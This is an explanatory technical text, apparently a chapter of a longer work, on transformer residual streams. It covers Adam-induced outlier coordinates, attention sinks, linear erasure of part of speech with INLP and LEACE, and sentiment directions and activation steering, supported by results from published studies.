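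In one of the rotated training runs, all sublayers used the same axes, but a fixed rotation separated these from the axes of the stream. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, while the vectors that the sublayers received, after the rotation was undone, were as heavy-tailed as in an ordinary model. When each read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared from both the stream and the vectors the sublayers received. The outliers thus follow the axes in which the weights are stored, and large ones develop only when many sublayers share those axes. The optimiser also works in those axes, so Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam, the standard optimiser for transformers, was the cause. They reached this conclusion by elimination and allowed that some other mechanism might be responsible.

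### How Adam depends on the axes

Training computes a gradient g for each weight, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a fixed multiple of g. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight w and uses both:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Dividing by √v̂ makes the steps about as large for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones. At the first step, m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so every weight moves by the same amount η, and its gradient affects only the direction.

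Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.1). SGD moves them along (1, 0.1), whichever axes we use. Adam's first step is along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (0.78, −0.64), and Adam's first step is along (1, −1), which is (1.41, 0) in the old axes. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though that choice has no effect on the model's output.

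The squaring in the second line causes this. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring each entry and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring, unless the rotation only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start but had differently rotated query and key matrices. With SGD, each pair stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent.

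This explains why Adam's behavior depends on the choice of axes, but not why a few coordinates become very large. If anything, a first step of equal size in every coordinate would spread a signal across them. Researchers have had to establish the link between Adam and outliers by experiment.

### Training without Adam

For the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with SGD plus momentum (a running average of the gradient, without Adam's division). SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The Adam model ended with a kurtosis more than 100 above the normal distribution's value of 3, while the SGD model stayed at about 3 throughout. Caples and Neuhaus leave open exactly how Adam aligns features with the axes.

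Kaul and colleagues ran a larger set of comparisons on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also built the optimiser OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to each weight matrix's gradient, computes the Adam step from the rotated gradient, and rotates that step back. Except where the table shows otherwise, these models have a single gain in each normalisation and a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one.

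| Training | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
| OrthoAdam, one gain per coordinate | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |

The OrthoAdam result is the best evidence that Adam causes the outliers, because OrthoAdam keeps Adam's speed and removes only its dependence on the model's axes. But the last two rows show that the outliers return when each coordinate has its own gain again, and also when the ordinary softmax is restored. The result for gains means that the earlier test by Elhage and colleagues showed only that normalisation is not the sole cause. In a longer run with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, the kurtosis was 446 for the first token and only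 20 for the rest. The Adam explanation doesn't predict this, since nothing in that set-up obviously favours the model's axes.

Other work also suggests that the optimiser has a large effect on outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports smaller outliers with lower learning rates and with a larger ε in Adam, which makes Adam's steps more like those of SGD. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) found the lowest ratio of largest to median activation with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole and passes Singh's rotation test.

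Adam benefits from some choices of axes. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), a GPT-2 model did clearly worse when a rotation mixed all 125 million of its weights. OrthoAdam, which rotates each matrix separately, performed almost as well as ordinary Adam. The benefit probably comes from not mixing weights from different matrices, rather than from the axes of the residual stream.

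### Rotations between independently trained models

If the Adam optimizer gave every coordinate a specific function, two models trained from different random seeds should differ mainly in the order and signs of their coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia models that differ only in their seeds, each with 70 million parameters and 512 coordinates. He ran the same text through two models, subtracted each model's mean vector, and fitted the rotation R that best maps one set of vectors onto the other.

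He then tried to reuse one model's sparse autoencoder on another model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. When he applied it directly to the other model's vectors, it reconstructed those of most layers worse than a constant guess would. When he first multiplied the vectors by the matrix R, it explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance.

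The fitted rotations look random. Their distance from the nearest reshuffling of the coordinates was 29.6, about what a random rotation would give, so most coordinates of one model have no counterpart in another. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation, but this is weaker evidence because a reshuffling would give about the same distance.

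That is compatible with a few special coordinates. If three outlier coordinates matched exactly between two models and everything else were random, the distance of 29.6 would fall by only about 0.1. Subtracting the mean also removes most of the value of any coordinate that is large but nearly constant. Together, the results suggest that Adam makes a few axes of the stream special, while the orientation of everything else is random.

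McCann's stronger claims need some caution. After the rotation, the activity of individual features in two Pythia models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so their features match much less closely than the reconstruction scores suggest. He also writes that the rotation transfers steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, but his experiments applied them only without the rotation. Those unrotated vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, disturbed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. The idea that rotating them first would fix this is reasonable but untested.

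### What the large values do

Current models have two kinds of outliers. Massive activations are extreme values in a few coordinates of a few tokens, usually including the first. Residual sinks are smaller and appear in the same coordinate at nearly every token. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both in Qwen3-235B. Coordinates 1423 and 1806 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and 1423 is also large at almost every other token.

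*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward sublayers add the huge values, which stay in the stream through the middle layers until a few late sublayers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 sublayers adds them and the 62nd cancels them. Nearly any word triggers them when it is the first word of the input.

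Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate triggers massive activations. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894 of the normalised input to the second feed-forward sublayer. In one example its value was 8.8 for the first token and about 1 or less for the others. When they fed the sublayer random numbers, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not if they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They found such a coordinate in all six models they examined. Sun and colleagues base their explanation on an approximation that held in only one of the six. They describe the trigger as a direction, and the two accounts could still agree if that direction lies close to a coordinate axis.

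The massive activations help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to the head. After normalisation, a token with massive activations looks almost the same in every text, because its other coordinates are tiny compared with the huge ones. Its key is therefore nearly constant, and heads can learn to attend to it by default.

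Residual sinks seem to work through the division in RMSNorm, which lets the model scale down all its other features by writing one large value. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except for one of 64, the large coordinate doubles the mean square, so normalisation shrinks the others to 0.71. The learned gain for such a coordinate is often tiny (Qiu and colleagues give 0.006 as an example), which would reduce the large value itself to 0.27.

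Researchers disagree about whether models need these very large values. When Qiu and colleagues capped the stream's values at 100 during training, training broke down, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss slightly. *S2D* (2026) attributes the extreme sizes mostly to the optimiser. Sun and colleagues normalised each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, which cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity. Replacing normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately did no harm in their models but clearly hurt those of Qiu and colleagues, whose standard learning rate was about 14 times higher. The large values may therefore matter mainly for keeping training stable at high learning rates.

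A model can also perform this function without an outlier. Qiu and colleagues added a small learned gate after each normalisation, which can scale features down directly. In a model that already had gates in its attention sublayers, this reduced the largest value from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss.

### What the outliers cost the other features

Large values increase rounding error when engineers store a model's numbers with few bits to save memory. An 8-bit format has 256 levels. If the largest value is 1,000, the levels are about 8 apart, and every value below 4 rounds to zero. With the coarsest 8-bit scheme that Kaul and colleagues tried, the perplexity of an ordinary 350-million-parameter GPT-2 rose from 16.4 to 52.5, while that of a model trained with OrthoAdam and the modified softmax rose only from 16.3 to 16.5. Rotating a trained model also helps, because a value of 1,000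 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates adds only about 16 to each.

Outlier coordinates are not much evidence that the transformer was wrong to add different kinds of information. An outlier coordinate holds mostly one large, often nearly constant quantity, rather than the inseparable mixture that critics on the forum complained about. This is close to the reserved place they wanted, and a linear readout can give that coordinate a weight near zero and use the rest. Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from averaged BERT vectors. Accuracy was 85.9 per cent with the outliers left in and 85.4 per cent with them removed. For RoBERTa the figures were 88.4 and 88.7 per cent. Outliers cause harm in operations that depend on the size of the whole vector, such as cosines, rounding and normalisation, and the same operations would affect features concatenated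 into one long vector.

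## Removing part of speech from the stream

A transformer that distinguishes nouns from verbs has learned to do so, because its input includes no part-of-speech vector. It stores this information in the same vector as everything else. If a researcher can delete part of speech from that vector and leave the rest usable, the two are still separable after being added together.

### What a probe can show

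Researchers usually look for such a feature with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a label from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe on layer 30 of Llama 3 8B tagged 92 per cent of English words correctly. Most of that accuracy does not require context, since a probe on the raw word embeddings, which contain none, reached 88 per cent. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well just by recognising the word.

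To measure this effect, Bondielli and colleagues gave every word a random tag and retrained the probe. A probe that only memorised words would do equally well on random and real tags. Their probe, with sparse autoencoder features as input, scored 54 per cent on random tags and 88 per cent on real ones.

The gap between two such scores is called selectivity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) measured it in 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, linear probes for inflection (such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense) stayed at 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at almost every depth, with a selectivity of 40 to 60 points. Probes for word identity became less accurate in deeper layers, and their selectivity was close to zero. Inflection thus seems to stay easy to read while word identity becomes harder to read, although picking one word out of thousands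 is also a more difficult task.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because no later sublayer reads it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe that detected the beginnings of phrases in BERT's last layer with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting this information did not make BERT any worse at predicting words. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in the small model Pythia-70M affect the verb that follows.

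### Erasing a label from every linear readout

Linear concept erasure changes a set of vectors so that no linear model can predict a label from them better than a constant guess. Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it uses, trains another on what remains, and repeats until the classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. For 12 coarse parts of speech, INLP removed 264 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

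Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss such as cross-entropy, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, giving every vector the same answer therefore does at least as well. For k parts of speech, equalising the means requires removing at most k − 1 directions.

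The simplest way to remove part of speech is to delete each vector's component along the differences between the classes' mean vectors, but this can damage other features. Suppose the first of two coordinates holds noun-ness (+1 for nouns, −1 for verbs) plus formality, and the second holds formality alone. Formality is unrelated to part of speech, so the noun and verb means differ only along (1, 0). A noun with formality 3 has the vector (4, 3). Deleting its component along (1, 0) leaves (0, 3) and removes the first coordinate's formality along with its noun-ness.

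LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids this by taking correlations between coordinates into account:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W "whitens" the data, meaning it rescales and mixes the coordinates until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the label in the whitened space, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The expression after the minus sign is an estimate of the part of x that correlates with the label. In the example, LEACE estimates noun-ness as the first coordinate minus the second, 4 − 3 = 1, and subtracts (1, 0). The result is (3, 3), which keeps the formality in both coordinates. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear map plus a constant erases the label with a smaller mean squared change to the vectors.

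### Word prediction without part of speech

In amnesic probing, a researcher deletes a property, measures how much the model's performance drops, and compares this with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part of speech from BERT's last layer, word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, compared with 89.7 per cent after deleting random directions.

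That looked like strong evidence that BERT uses part of speech, but removing 264 directions may remove much else. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with both methods. The last two columns give word-prediction accuracy in per cent:

| Method and label | Projections | Part of speech removed | Random directions removed |
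|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 12 coarse tags | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| INLP, 45 fine tags | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| LEACE, 12 coarse tags | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| LEACE, 45 fine tags | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |

Deleting the coarse tags with LEACE causes a drop of about 4 points, so most of the 32-point drop reported in 2020 probably came from deleting other information along with the tags. Deleting the fine tags, which also distinguish singular from plural nouns and present from past tense, causes a 23-point drop. Random deletions of the same size have almost no effect, so BERT does use the directions that encode the tags.

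The input in these tests included the words BERT had to predict, so the accuracy mostly measures whether the last layer still identifies the word. Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT with those words hidden. Deleting coarse part of speech with INLP then reduced accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, with the largest drops for function words. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 per cent for determiners and from 78 to 4 per cent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 per cent for nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

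This is probably because a function word's part of speech nearly identifies the word. English has few determiners, and "the" and "a" make up most of their occurrences, so removing information about the class also removes much of the information about the word. The mean vector of all nouns, by contrast, carries little information about which noun is present. The same fact weakens another control, in which researchers give the model the correct tags back and retrain its last step. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that accuracy then recovered to about 97 per cent, but a determiner tag alone leaves few possible words.

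### Erasure at every layer

Later layers can rebuild information deleted from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

Belrose and colleagues therefore erased it at the input to every layer, right after normalisation, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's inputs, ran the erased vectors through that layer, fitted LEACE to what came out, and continued to the last layer. They did this for three LLaMA and four Pythia models, using about four million automatically tagged tokens to fit the erasure and another four million to test it. As a control, they erased random subspaces of the same size. The table gives the loss of four of the models in bits per byte of text:

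| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | Guessing from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depend on the directions that carry part of speech, but it is less clear whether those directions carry only part of speech. If removing them erased nothing else, a model would still have information about the topic and the preceding words, and should easily beat a guess based on word frequencies. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than that guess. Errors may compound from layer to layer, since each layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

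An older method, which erases the same part-of-speech tags but ignores correlations between features, raised the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24, compared with 1.73 for LEACE. Both methods remove all linear information about the tags, so the difference must come from damage to other information. How much of LEACE's own increase comes from such damage is unknown.

### What erasure leaves behind and what it takes along

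A non-linear function can still recover a label when the class means are equal. Suppose that half of all nouns lie at +1 along some direction, the other half at −1, and all verbs at 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, so no linear readout can tell them apart, but the absolute value can. An MLP sublayer could compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general method can prevent every non-linear function from recovering the label without damaging the rest of the vector.

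The scrubbing erased part of speech only for linear readouts, so the scrubbed models may have kept some information about it. If they could still use that information, removing it too would have raised their loss even further, so its presence would not weaken the evidence that the models rely on part of speech.

Erasing part of speech can also remove properties correlated with it. Suppose that 80 per cent of the nouns in a text are concrete words, but 20 per cent of the verbs are. Suppose also that, after erasure, a linear readout averages c on concrete words and a on abstract ones, whatever their part of speech. Its average is then 0.8c + 0.2a for nouns and 0.2c + 0.8a for verbs. Erasure makes these averages equal, which forces c = a, so the readout can no longer detect concreteness. A linear readout can still detect concreteness only if its average differs between nouns and verbs among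 the concrete words or among the abstract ones.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this dilemma arises for any two associated yes-or-no labels. In its experiments on image embeddings, LEACE weakened the useful label and left the erased one readable within groups. This kind of damage is not a reason to avoid adding features together. Even if a model stored concreteness and part of speech in separate coordinates, the concreteness coordinate would still help to predict part of speech, so complete linear erasure would have to alter it too.

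### Grammar across languages

Models trained on many languages have to store which language a text is in alongside its grammar. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, studied 88 languages in XLM-R, an encoder whose vectors have 768 coordinates. Once they subtracted each language's mean, the vectors of different languages filled similar subspaces in the middle layers, so the languages differed largely by a shift. Moving vectors from one language's mean to another's, and projecting them onto the second language's subspace, raised the share of predicted tokens in the second language from 10 to 47 per cent.

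Chang and colleagues then looked for the directions that best separate given groups of vectors. The directions that separated languages grouped them loosely by family and stayed almost the same from layer 5 to layer 9. Other directions separated nouns, verbs and adjectives, and words from all languages fell into the same clusters. A third set encoded position in the same way for every language.

They describe these sets of directions as "often orthogonal", but their evidence is a series of plots in which one property can be read without interference from another. They point out that small subspaces of a large space tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. With 768 coordinates, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04. The plots therefore show that language, position and part of speech remain separate in the sum, but not that training made their directions closer to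 perpendicular than chance would, as it seems to have done with position and context in GPT-2.

Later models show a similar arrangement. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B often use the same directions for number, gender and tense in many languages. Deleting only the shared features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to close to chance. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) shows that the languages themselves can still be distinguished, since translations of the same sentences form clear clusters by language in layers 8 and 16 of Llama 3.2 1B.

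### Grammar and meaning in current models

A rise in prediction loss can't show whether erasure damaged the rest of the vector or the model simply needed part of speech. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, avoided this problem by measuring grammar and meaning separately in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The meanings mostly cancel out, which leaves a direction for the grammar. For the meaning, they averaged translations of a sentence into six languages. They then deleted one direction or the other from each sentence's vector and ran two tests:

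| Direction deleted | Part-of-speech sequence identified | Paraphrase among the three nearest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Grammar | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |

These scores come from the best layer for each test, so no layer kept much linearly readable grammar after the deletion. Deleting the grammar direction of a randomly chosen sequence had little effect on either score. These results are the best evidence so far that it is possible to remove grammar from the sum without removing the meaning.

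A second measure, which compares the neighbourhoods of whole sets of sentences, showed a less clean separation between grammar and meaning. Deleting meaning hardly changed grammatical similarity, but deleting grammar reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the grammar direction includes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. The direction also varies with the sentence's grammar, so no single projection produces these results for all sentences.

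The parts of speech also don't each have a single direction of their own. Bondielli and colleagues needed 498 sparse autoencoder features to identify part-of-speech tags about as well as they could with all 130,000, and 12 per cent of the 498 were used for more than one tag. For example, features for adjectives often responded to nouns.

Acevedo and colleagues edited vectors they had extracted from the model, so their results don't show how the model would behave after the deletion. Solinsky and Pakhomov edited a narrower feature, grammatical number, while Pythia-70M was running. After a prompt such as "the men in the park", the model normally produces a plural verb such as "are". Removing the plural features from the subject noun made the model produce singular verbs such as "is", and adding them to singular nouns had the opposite effect. Editing the singular features worked less well, which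 suggests that the model represents number as "plural or not" rather than as two opposites. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

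## Finding, removing and adding a sentiment direction

A model predicts the next word of a film review better if it tracks whether the review is favourable or hostile, which can vary independently of grammar. Many researchers expect a transformer to store sentiment along a single direction of the residual stream, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. This is an instance of the linear representation hypothesis, which in its simplest form is the idea that a model represents each high-level property of a text along one direction. Sentiment is a good test case because researchers have found such a direction, removed it, and added more of it to the stream while a model generated text.

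### Five methods and one direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, searched for the direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They wrote short film reviews from a template, with an adjective such as "incredible" or "horrible", and collected the stream's vectors at the adjective. They then derived a direction in five ways:

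- the difference between the mean positive and the mean negative vector
- the weights of a linear classifier
- the first principal component, along which the vectors vary most
- the line between the centres of two clusters, which an algorithm finds without labels
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until swapping the component along it between two prompts changes the model's prediction as much as possible

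In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. The clustering method used only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, but its direction also picked out positive and negative words in ordinary web text. In a Pythia model, a direction found in the same way did the same for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

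The value along the direction also depends on context. In phrases such as "Don't doubt it", the value for "doubt" starts out negative in GPT-2 small and is usually positive by the tenth layer. If it starts at −2, for example, the sublayers in between must add a total of 4 to bring it to 2.

To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the component along it, in one layer of Pythia 1.4B. With the DAS direction, this reversed the model's prediction for all the template reviews and for 53.5 per cent of phrases from real reviews. With the other four directions, it reversed the prediction for only 12 to 17 per cent of the real phrases, and with a random direction for 0.6 per cent. Similar directions can therefore have quite different effects. Using two or three directions with DAS gave slightly worse results on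 the real phrases, so there was no sign that sentiment needed more than one.

### Sentiment stored at commas

The ablation experiment tested Pythia 2.8B on real reviews that contained a comma. It included only reviews the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Deleting the sentiment direction from every token in every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Deleting random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

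Tigges and colleagues found that deleting the direction only at commas caused nearly half of this drop, reducing accuracy to 82 per cent. A comma has no sentiment of its own, but attention heads copy sentiment to it from the preceding words, and later heads read that sentiment from the comma. Replacing the whole vector at each comma with an average comma vector reduced accuracy to 81 per cent, barely lower than deleting the direction alone did. So almost all the information at the commas that mattered for this task seems to have been along a single direction in a 2,560-dimensional space.

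The same model also read stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Swapping the information at the commas alone weakened the correct prediction by 37 per cent, and swapping it in the phrases before them weakened it by 38 per cent. In a version with full stops, the punctuation mattered more as more irrelevant tokens followed each phrase. With 22 such tokens, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases.

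### More than one axis in newer models

Larger models distinguish emotions by more than whether they are good or bad. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's vectors over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The axis along which the 171 resulting vectors varied most ran from fear to joy. It correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.81) but accounted for only 26 per cent of the variance. A second axis, which accounted for 15 per cent, roughly followed arousal, the intensity of an emotion.

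*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) warns that a direction fitted to positive and negative examples can easily mix sentiment with excitement. If most of the positive examples are excited and most of the negative ones are gloomy, the direction will partly measure excitement.

Sonnet 4.5 also collects information about emotion at tokens that have no emotional content of their own. The emotion vectors' activity during the model's reply had a correlation of 0.87 with their activity at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and 0.59 with their activity at the punctuation ending the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing direction that represents a character's emotion at every token. The vectors represent the emotion relevant at the current point in the text, and attention can retrieve other emotions from earlier tokens.

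In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between positive and negative text lies along one direction. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a change to a restaurant booking, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and subtracted the vector of each negative text from that of its positive partner.

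The average of these differences over many events pointed almost the same way as the direction fitted on other events, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But in a typical pair, only 17 to 30 per cent of the difference's squared length lay along that direction. Both results can be true because averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair. For instance, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), but only a fifth of each vector's squared length lies along that average.

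Much of the remainder must come from the wording of each event, but some depends on tone and audience. For example, Du and colleagues could identify the tone of an unseen event from the remainder better than chance. A single direction describes what positive texts have in common, but a particular positive text also differs from its negative version in many other ways. Still, the ablation in Pythia shows that a model can depend heavily on one direction among many, so a component's length doesn't measure its importance.

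### "Love" minus "Hate"

Deleting a direction tests whether a model uses it. Adding to it, known as steering, is a more direct test of whether the sum can take in something new and leave the rest usable. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), the vector comes from just two prompts. The method runs "Love" and "Hate" through the model separately, records the stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts one result from the other. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the stream of a new prompt at the same layer:

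h ← h + c · (h_Love − h_Hate)

The subtraction cancels much of what the two prompts share, such as their position and length. The coefficient c sets the strength, and researchers find a good layer and coefficient by trial. In one example, an unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". The model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when the vector was added at the start of the prompt.

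A similar vector for weddings shows that the effect can be quite specific. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 to over 90 per cent. At a moderate strength, it also improved the model's predictions on sentences about weddings, while its predictions on other sentences stayed about as good as before. In other cases, steering makes the text less fluent. When Turner and colleagues used it to make the model OPT less toxic, the toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

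Pushing the same distance in opposite directions does not always have equal and opposite effects, as we would expect if sentiment were a simple scale. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) reports that a "good news" direction worked both ways in small Llama and Qwen models, and that subtracting it turned 70 to 84 per cent of neutral prompts negative. However, *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) found that steering from anger towards joy kept the text fluent, while steering towards anger produced garbled profanity.

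An added vector can also affect much later tokens. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write passages about two meaningless places with names such as "Zone K7". They then reran the finished text through the model, adding a positive or negative vector only at the tokens about one of the zones. When they turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone, five of the seven models tended to favour a zone with the positive vector and avoid one with the negative vector. The text was identical in all conditions, so the effect must have come from the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, which suggests that the models associated the vector's meaning with the zone rather than with themselves.

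### What normalisation does to a large vector

A large coefficient does not make the numbers in the network explode. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the final vector after steering with strength α as

h + αv + R(α)

where h is the stream before the addition, v is the steering vector, and R(α) is the sum of everything that later sublayers write. Each of these sublayers first normalises its input. However large α is, the sublayer therefore receives a vector of roughly standard size, and its output stays below a fixed limit. The term αv can grow without limit, but the model normalises the final vector too before turning it into word scores.

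If the stream is (3, 4) and RMSNorm has no gains, the root mean square is 3.54 and the next sublayer receives (0.85, 1.13). Adding 100 to the first coordinate changes the stream to (103, 4), and the sublayer then receives (1.41, 0.05). The steered coordinate has grown by only two thirds, but the other has shrunk by 95 per cent. Normalisation limits the size of the disturbance but doesn't protect the other information in the vector. As α grows, the word scores at that token come to depend on v alone.

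A huge addition to one token does less damage to the other tokens, because attention computes its keys and values from the normalised vector, so the steered token can't send a huge vector to the rest. If researchers steer only the first few tokens of a prompt, the model may therefore continue sensibly even with a very large coefficient. The useful range of strengths is narrower when they steer every token, because the addition then changes all of them directly.

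The useful range also depends on the layer. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) notes that the stream vector tends to grow longer with depth, so a coefficient that is too strong for an early layer may have little effect in a late one. The paper proposes rotating the stream vector towards the desired direction, which keeps its length the same. Others express the strength as a fraction of the stream vector's typical length. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, used a strength of 0.5 to shift Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences among activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed text about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on a chess-style Elo scale, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

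### Adding several vectors at once

Adding vectors for several attributes at once, such as "formal", "brief" and "cheerful", works poorly in practice. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found two geometric reasons in Llama 3.2 3B. Vectors for different attributes can differ in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so the longest dominates the sum. The vectors also overlap, with a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". By the interference formula for linear readouts, adding "concise" and "expert" at length 1 gives a reading of only 0.55 for each, while adding "casual" and "empathetic" gives 1.46 for each.

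ORBIT, the method that they propose instead, collects the directions for all the chosen attributes into one subspace. At each token that points away from what the user wants, it rotates the part of the vector inside that subspace towards a combined target and leaves the rest alone. The table gives the average score for the requested attributes in Llama 3.2 3B, as another language model rated them from 0 to 10:

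| Attributes requested | Unsteered | Vectors added | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.11 |
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.79 |
| One personality trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| Two personality traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
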